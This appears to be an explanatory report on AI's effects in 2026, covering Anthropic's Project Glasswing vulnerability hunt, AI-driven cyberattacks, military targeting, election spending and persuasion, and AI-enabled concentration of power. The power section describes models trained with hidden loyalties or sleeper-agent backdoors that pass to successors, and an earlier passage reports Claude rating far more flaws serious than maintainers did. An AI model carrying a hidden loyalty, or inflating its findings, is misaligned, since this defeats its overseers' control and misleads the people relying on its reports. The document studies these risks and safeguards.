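By April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not release the model to the public but gave access to chosen defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use.

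The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It found another in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated as serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with a weaker Claude model. This is the project's clearest success, because Firefox normally updates itself, so most users get the fixes.

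Progress was slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. The table shows the totals Anthropic published for this software on November 2, 2026.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| Anthropic or the firms reported it to the maintainers | 5,087 |
| The maintainers fixed it | 629 |

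After almost seven months, maintainers had fixed about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them, and users still had to install the fixes. In the 90-day example above, 60 percent of organizations had finished both steps.

Critics and supporters read these numbers differently. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, because it uses Anthropic's public list of individual flaws instead of the company's totals. But it also shows that Anthropic had added 4,613 entries to that list since early September, so many maintainers had had little time to respond. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the figures omit flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed quietly in their own products. The project may therefore have achieved a good deal more than the figures show, but outsiders have to rely on the partners'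 own accounts of those fixes.

VulnCheck, a security company, found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 flaws it could trace to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. But one would also expect a low number if the project were working, since its aim was to fix flaws before attackers used them.

There is better evidence that Claude exaggerated how serious the flaws were. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude called 91.5 percent serious and the maintainers called 51.3 percent serious, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

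In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Anthropic's Mythos model was better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla's results suggest that Mythos was at least better than Anthropic's previous model, though Mozilla may also have searched harder when it used Mythos. Schneier also objected that Anthropic withheld the details. Withholding them makes Anthropic's claims hard to check, but publishing details of unfixed flaws would help attackers.

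### Who has time to write the fixes?

*Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) reports that more than 100 developers worked for about two months on the Firefox fixes. Pancake is the pen name of a programmer who, mostly alone and as a hobby, maintains radare2, a tool for examining other programs. In the fall of 2026, Anthropic's scanner sent pancake 372 well-written reports in one email, and pancake found no false alarms among them. The project's rules call for publishing and fixing any known flaw within 24 hours.

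Other maintainers got worse reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used file-transfer program curl, received 45. He concluded that 19 of the 34 he examined were not security flaws, Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The security team for a group of major JavaScript projects, which much of the web relies on, stopped work for almost three weeks in September and October 2026. Unpaid volunteers do most of the security work on such projects (Gascón 2026, *Newsletter #017*), and the team wanted them to feel free to rest.

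Maintainers' time is what Teece calls a complementary asset, because defenders need it to benefit from finding flaws. Mozilla had a large staff, so it could use a list of flaws to make its browser safer within weeks. A volunteer can need months to work through the same list, and the unfixed flaws become more dangerous as attackers' models improve.

### The attacks of fall 2026

Open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best models in cybersecurity, so one as good as Mythos Preview might have been expected around October or November 2026. Attacks that used AI did increase at about that time, with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reporting "a marked rise" since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining software designed for testing an organization's own defenses with cheap open models or illegally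 resold access to other companies' models.

These agents worked faster than human attackers, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. But the NCSC said that they exploited no new kinds of weakness, that defenders could easily detect them, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

Glasswing could have done little to stop most of these attacks, because its partners looked for unknown flaws in important software, while the attackers were finding things like forgotten keys and unprotected connections. Three weeks earlier, the NCSC had noted that large companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

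On December 5 the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI against government agencies and critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Skinner, 2026). People still chose the targets and supervised the AI agents, according to ThreatRoundup (2026). The FBI did not name victims or say how many attacks there had been, so the size of the problem is hard to judge.

The FBI's warning centered on a free testing tool that attackers began to misuse within weeks of its release in July. A popular code-sharing site removed the tool on October 8. Researchers later counted 8,427 copies visible online, about 90 percent of which had first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers or companies testing their own systems, but the count still shows that a takedown can do little once people have copies.

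The NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because automated defenses are not yet reliable, and it thinks attackers' tools will improve. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC reported on December 1 that two AI models had solved the hardest simulated attack the UK's AI Security Institute had built. The NCSC advised organizations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install fixes within hours.

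### When a hurried fix causes an outage

Installing a fix within hours leaves little time to test it. If each hurried fix has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing down an important system, an organization that installs 300 of them has about a one in four chance of causing at least one outage. In 2012, a faulty installation did enough damage in 45 minutes to cause Knight Capital's collapse.

Between November 11 and 17, 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. The US director of national intelligence said that patching had caused the National Security Agency's outage.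 Organizations were hurrying to fix flaws that AI had found, and such work can cause failures.

One confirmed case is not enough to blame AI for the whole series of outages. But it shows that defenders have to weigh the risk of being attacked before they install a fix against the risk that the fix itself causes problems. A hospital might reasonably wait a day to test a fix that a web shop would install at once.

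### Who gets chosen to defend

Anthropic chose who could use Mythos, and most of the partners it named were very large companies. At one partner bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Criminals who give up on a bank with that protection may try one without it. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, also got the model before smaller competitors did.

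Some of the benefits, though, reached everyone. When the Linux Foundation or Mozilla fixes a flaw, everyone who uses the software is safer, including people who have never heard of Mythos. This is a good reason to give early access to the maintainers of widely used software, whatever their size. The case is weaker for a company that will mainly protect itself, though a failure at a major bank can also hurt people who are not its customers.

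Anthropic widened access during the year. In June it added about 150 organizations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and in October it let qualified security professionals apply for different levels of access. Each new user makes the program fairer but adds to the risk that someone steals or misuses the model. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run large security projects. That would answer part of the complaint, because a seller has an interest in pleasing its biggest customers.

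Staged release is easier to justify when it is short and the chosen users are fixing systems that others depend on. In Glasswing's case, a general release in April would have given attackers the model while nearly all the flaws were unfixed. Fixes have been slow since then, which makes the defenders' head start less useful than Anthropic hoped but also means an immediate release would have been more dangerous.

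### Taking hacking out of an open model

Companies that release open weights can't choose their users, but they can try to make the model worse at hacking. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 percent.

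The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. Even so, attackers got a far more capable model than they had before. Much of its ability probably comes from general skill at reading and writing code, which Moonshot could not remove without ruining the product. Anyone who downloads the model can also train it further on the missing material. Moonshot's precaution may stop some unskilled attackers, but defenders still need time to install fixes. The precaution also makes the model somewhat less useful to volunteers who want to test their own software and don't have access to Mythos.

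### Biology

A head start may help defenders less against biological attacks than against software attacks, because the human body can't be updated like software. Developing a vaccine or treatment takes months or years, even when scientists have identified the threat. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

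But an attacker also needs materials and laboratory skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI could supply some of those skills. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to try biology tasks in a real laboratory, either with or without AI models. Both groups could use the internet. About 5 percent of those with AI and 7 percent of those without it completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

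This is much stronger evidence than a written exam, because participants had to do the work by hand. But only four people with AI and five without it succeeded, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. The group with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks, though these differences were not statistically significant either.

We can also learn little from the trial about later models. Its participants used models from mid-2025, before the steep rise in agents' scores on the Remote Labor Index. That index does not measure laboratory work, but the rise shows how quickly a result can go out of date. In September 2026 Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* treated that model as having reached the company's lower risk threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns known types of weapon. The trial also did not test people with scientific training, who might be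 better able to use an AI's advice.

### Maven and the war in Iran

Armed forces have their own reasons to want AI before their enemies get it. The US military's Maven system, which the software company Palantir supplies, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence and helps officers choose targets. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University describes exercises in which a US Army unit with Maven needed about 20 people for targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

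The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on February 28, 2026. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Military planners had probably chosen many of the targets beforehand, so the figure may overstate how much time Maven saved. The United States and Israel also had much stronger air forces than Iran, so they would have had the advantage without AI.

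One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision about a strike, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

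Outdated intelligence could have led to the same mistake without AI. NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 after American intelligence officers relied on old maps. But a faster system can leave people less time to notice such errors. If 50 analysts each work an eight-hour shift to check 1,000 targets, they have 24 minutes per target, which may not be enough to find a recent picture and see that a building is now a school. The public does not yet know whether something like this happened at Minab, because it does not know who checked the target, what they saw or how long they had.

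## Political influence and stability when a few hold the strongest AI agents

In the war with Iran, AI helped the side that was already much stronger. A technology that quickly reverses which side is stronger can be more dangerous, because the side about to fall behind may choose to fight while it still has the better chance.

### Why a fast shift in power can cause a war

Wars destroy things that both sides want, so two countries that agree on who would probably win should both prefer a settlement. In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon explained why they sometimes fight anyway. One reason is that each side has secrets and may bluff. Another is the commitment problem, in which a rising side cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell argued that large, rapid shifts in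 power caused several kinds of war that scholars had explained separately.

Suppose a declining country and a rising one both claim an oil field that will yield 1 unit of income a year for ten years. A war would destroy a tenth of the field, and the declining country would have a 0.6 probability of winning if it fought today. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 × 0.9 = 5.4 units to it. If it waits, the rising country can give it at most 1 unit this year, the field's whole yield. From next year, the rising country has no reason to give the declining country more than it could expect to gain by fighting then for the remaining nine years of income.

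| Declining country's chance of winning next year | Value of waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1 + 0.55 × 9 × 0.9 = 5.46 | Peace |
| 0.30 | 1 + 0.30 × 9 × 0.9 = 3.43 | War now |

Both countries would gain if the rising country could guarantee the declining one 5.5 units over the ten years. The rising country would keep 4.5 units, more than the 3.6 it can expect from a war now. But the declining country knows that the rising one will be strong enough next year to break this promise.

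The speed of the change matters more than its size. If the declining country's chance of winning fell by 5 percentage points a year for six years, to 0.30, waiting would be worth more than fighting in each year.

The model assumes that both sides know the odds, that a war settles the dispute for good, and that no outsider can enforce a promise. It also assumes that war does little damage. If fighting destroyed more than about 70 percent of the field, the declining country would keep the peace even if its chance of winning were about to fall to 0.30. A nuclear war can destroy at least that much, which is one reason to doubt that a fast shift would lead to open war between nuclear powers.

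States might attack each other's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state close to building AI far beyond human ability would frighten its rivals into sabotaging the project, by hacking its data centers or even bombing them. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" and think the threat of sabotage could deter states from trying to dominate others.

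Deterrence of this kind requires each state to know how advanced the others' AI is. That is hard to know when the strongest models are unreleased, and a state that guesses wrong could attack a project that was no threat to it. The danger also depends on how fast better AI turns into military strength. The British navy had the first full-length aircraft carrier but failed to make good use of it for most of two decades. If armed forces need that long to reorganize around AI agents, power may shift slowly enough that waiting remains a better choice than attacking.

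### Campaign money

AI companies and their investors have mostly sought power at home by legal means, including campaign donations. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two networks of campaign groups that spent heavily on the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Anthropic gave its money to a related nonprofit on the condition that none of it went to elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*), but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million.

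The AI industry's groups spent $27.9 million on candidates and their opponents spent $44.4 million, according to figures that *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) takes from Transformer's spending tracker. The industry's side had seemed to be the richer one, and its group Leading the Future began with about $100 million. The opponents' total includes money from two groups that Gage calls populist, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together. They drew on tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors, and tried to defeat politicians rather than elect them.

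The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write a state law on AI safety, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost despite the larger spending on his side, but the industry gained little because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

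By Gage's count, Leading the Future entered three competitive races in the general election and lost all three. Of the three, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, considers only the South Carolina Senate race competitive. The network reportedly spent $4.8 million in that race on the Republican Darline Graham. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline."

Public First supported candidates in both parties, and its results suggest that party mattered more than money. Of the nine candidates Gage names, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. All 11 of the populist groups' targets were defeated, but Jon Husted of Ohio was on both groups' lists, so only ten people lost. Nine of them were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, whose defeat the Democratic wave cannot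 explain.

The industry's money may also have become a liability. According to *The AI Election* (2026), by the advocacy group Tech Oversight, an ad in North Carolina attacked the Republican Laurie Buckhout for being backed by an AI super PAC. The group counted 136 races with ads about holding technology companies to account, compared with two such ads from 2020 to 2024. Sledge found that by late October, only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told Sledge that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

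It is less clear that AI changed many votes. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a pre-election poll in which less than 0.5 percent of voters named AI or data centers as their most important issue. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. Both figures could be right, because the first poll asked people to name one issue and the second asked about AI directly. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win, while Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside local contests. The industry lost 40 of the 41 local contests, which are the best evidence of voters' views because data centers were the only thing on the ballot.

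### Persuasion

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). About 90 percent of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party. In one study, more than 70 percent of the AI videos had no disclosure of AI use (reported in Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

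Republicans used AI ads far more than Democrats did and lost badly, but they might have done even worse without them. Many of the ads were jokes or exaggerations that nobody would mistake for real footage. *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) describes one that showed Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, as Batman. The Democrats could have bought the same tools, so the Republicans had no technological lead. A modern party can also copy a successful ad within days, whereas Luther had the pamphlet market largely to himself because the Church was slow to respond with pamphlets of its own.

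Foreign governments have used AI for propaganda too. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind a Russian campaign and an Iranian one (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The Russian operators used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents and ran a fake research center in Latin America. Its local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. Some of the operators' claims spread far enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. Their AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

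Both campaigns did best when they gained credibility from a research center or a news outlet. AI made the articles easier to write, but people still had to set up the center and get editors to accept the articles. OpenAI can report only the campaigns it detects, and it cannot see what people do with open-weight models.

Experiments show that chatbots can change people's political opinions. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had Americans talk with a chatbot about the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale, while one that argued for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland produced shifts of around 10 points.

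In another 2025 study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to each person made little difference. A small open-weight model trained to persuade was about as persuasive as one of OpenAI's leading models of the time. A group without access to the strongest AI could therefore still have a very persuasive chatbot. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

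People in these studies had agreed to talk with a chatbot, but most voters would not spend ten minutes talking with one run by a campaign. If a campaign persuaded 2 percent of voters to have such a conversation, and 4 percent of those changed their vote, it would gain fewer than one vote for every thousand voters.

A company whose chatbot people already use can reach voters through its answers, and a slight bias in ChatGPT's answers could reach more people than any campaign. So far, few Americans seem to rely on chatbots for voting decisions. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a survey in which 8 percent of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. In the conversations that researchers examined, most political questions were factual, such as when the election was. When chatbots answered questions about how to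 vote, they were right about 92 to 95 percent of the time, though less often in Spanish.

Voters in other countries may be further along in using AI. A quarter of Israelis said they intended to use a chatbot to decide how to vote in the 2026 election, or were considering it, according to *Inside the world's first 'AI election'* (Kennedy, 2026).

### Seizing power with fewer people

On December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. A special forces commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag lawmakers out. Enough lawmakers got into the building to vote against the decree, and martial law ended within hours.

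People who try to seize power usually need soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom can refuse or warn others. Suppose each person in a plot has a 3 percent chance of exposing it. A plot that needs 100 people has about a 5 percent chance of staying secret, while one that needs ten has a 74 percent chance. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for the research organization Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove the protection that comes from needing many people.

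The argument starts from the premise that if AI can do the work of soldiers, analysts and civil servants, a leader needs fewer people's consent. A president could replace reluctant officials with AI agents that obey only the president, and a general could replace reluctant soldiers with autonomous weapons that obey only the general.

A plotter might not need to hold office. Someone who controls a model's training could give it a hidden loyalty, so that it behaves normally until it has a chance to help that person. If the army then bought the model, it would unknowingly install agents loyal to the plotter. A model that helps build its successor could pass the loyalty on, and later engineers might never learn of it.

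Finally, the head of an AI company or a government project could have exclusive access to an unreleased model that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design, and could run enormous numbers of copies. If those copies also sped up AI research, the lead would grow. Davidson and colleagues worry most about a small group with all of these advantages, because opponents would have neither an insider to warn them nor comparable AI.

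Experiments suggest that hidden loyalties are technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. But auditors can sometimes find hidden objectives. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic researchers gave a model one and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the team that could only talk to the model did not.

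A coup of this kind would still face serious obstacles. Most soldiers and police officers are still human, and AI agents cannot hold a capital city without physical machines. Data centers need electricity and staff, so opponents could cut the power. A plotter would also struggle to test whether a secretly loyal model would obey, since a realistic test could expose the plot. These obstacles make a coup by AI alone unlikely soon, but they offer less protection against a president or general who already commands armed people and needs AI only to replace those who would refuse to take part.

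### When governments no longer need workers

Ordinary people might also lose power without a coup. In their 2025 essay series "The Intelligence Curse," Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine describe one way this could happen. They compare AI to oil. A government that earns its money from oil depends less on educated, healthy taxpayers, and some oil-rich governments neglect their people. If AI did most of the work, governments and companies would have less reason to invest in people, and workers could no longer win concessions by going on strike.

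In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) describes an outcome he considers unlikely but catastrophic, which involves two separate dangers. The first is that a few companies could dominate the world economy and punish a country by cutting off its access to AI. This danger shrinks if rivals can catch up cheaply. The second is that elites could stop needing everyone else's labor, which cheap AI would not prevent. Open-weight models therefore protect people against a monopoly better than they protect workers against becoming unnecessary.

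One objection is that oil does not always have this effect. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its government saved much of the money in a public fund. In a 2011 article covering more than a century, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found that oil and minerals did not generally make countries less democratic. Governments also still depend heavily on workers. Personal income and payroll taxes supplied more than 80 percent of US federal revenue in 2024.

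The commitment problem strengthens the argument, though. The owners of AI could promise today to share their future income, then break that promise once they no longer needed workers or feared strikes. Workers would be safer if they got something now that is hard to take back, such as shares in the companies or a public fund like Norway's. Voters have the most power to demand this while the economy still depends on them.

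### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that even the elites could lose control. Companies, governments and culture serve human interests partly because they need people as workers, customers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, each institution has less reason to respond to what people want. A company that lets AI make its decisions may beat one that waits for human approval, so its rivals have to do the same. AI-run companies could then lobby for laws that suit them, and governments that rely on AI for advice and revenue would find it hard to refuse.

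This outcome could happen without anyone wanting it and without the AI systems rebelling. Each decision to rely on AI a little more could make sense for whoever makes it, just as buying a faster cable makes sense for each trading firm, but together these decisions could leave everyone worse off.

The main objection is that people could use AI to stop their loss of influence. An AI agent that served someone's interests would warn them that they were losing influence and help them organize with others. Shareholders and voters would also keep their legal rights to replace managers and governments that ignored them. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that good advice does not solve a problem of competition, since a country that slows down alone may fall behind. That seems right for rivalry between countries, where no authority can make them all follow the same rule, but the argument is less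 convincing within a country, where the government can often do this for companies.

### How experts rate the danger

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. Experts gave AI-driven concentration of power an average severity of 3.47 out of 5, close to the top score of 3.49. On average, they put the chance that it would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 at 18 percent. When all the experts were asked to choose three top concerns, 23.5 percent included concentration of power, second only to the 26.8 percent who included weapons and cyberattacks.

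The survey's definition of this risk included unfair distribution of benefits and growing inequality, so the 18 percent is not an estimate of the chance of a coup. An outcome could count as "catastrophic" if it caused a financial loss of more than $100 billion. American workers lose more than three times that amount in a year when their share of national income falls by one percentage point. The 18 percent is an average, with a margin of error from 12 to 25 percent.

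The experts thought that practical, affordable safeguards would reduce the risk of concentrated power less than some other risks. With such safeguards, their estimate fell from 18 to 11 percent for concentration of power and from 17 to 7 percent for the dangers of an AI race. One expert's explanation was that the organizations developing AI are often also the ones best placed to benefit from it.

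### What limits concentrated power

Voters are the most visible limit so far. Only 26 percent of American voters view AI positively and 46 percent view it negatively, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 bills on AI in 2025. Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a law in early 2027 requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models. He wrote the day after the election, when it seemed that Democrats might have 56 Senate seats and need only four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. President Trump would still have to sign the law, and Hashim thinks his signature is possible but far from certain.

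Voters can punish only what they know about. They could see data centers and campaign ads, but they cannot see who instructs an unreleased model.

Courts can force companies and officials to reveal such things, and they can remove leaders who break the law. South Korea's Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, four months after he declared martial law. But courts rely on officials and police officers to carry out their rulings. If AI agents replaced many of those people, the courts' power would depend largely on whether the agents followed the law or their boss.

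Competition between AI companies limits each one's power as long as their models are close in ability. OpenAI's president and Anthropic's chief executive funded opposing sides in the midterms, so they are unlikely to conspire with each other. But competition also pushes each company to move faster and check less. A company that used its agents to speed up its own research might get so far ahead that its rivals could no longer limit its power.

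Wider access to the strongest models would reduce the danger of one group having far better AI than everyone else, but it could also give criminals a better hacking tool. Davidson and colleagues suggest sharing these models with several organizations that can check one another. A legislature, for example, could use the same model as the president's staff to examine a budget or an emergency order. They also want developers to publish rules that forbid models from helping anyone seize power, record how staff use the models, and let outsiders check the models for hidden loyalties. Armed forces could buy AI from more than one supplier, so that no single compromised model could control them.

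The US government has started to introduce some checks, but they are voluntary. In September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before the standards are ready.

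Auditors could make it harder for an executive to misuse a model secretly, especially if they have the kind of access that helped three of Anthropic's four teams find the hidden objective. But the companies choose and pay their own auditors, who may not want to lose a client. The accord also depends on the president's administration, so it offers little protection against a president who misuses AI. Congress could reduce that weakness by requiring the audits by law and having the auditors report to Congress as well as the White House.
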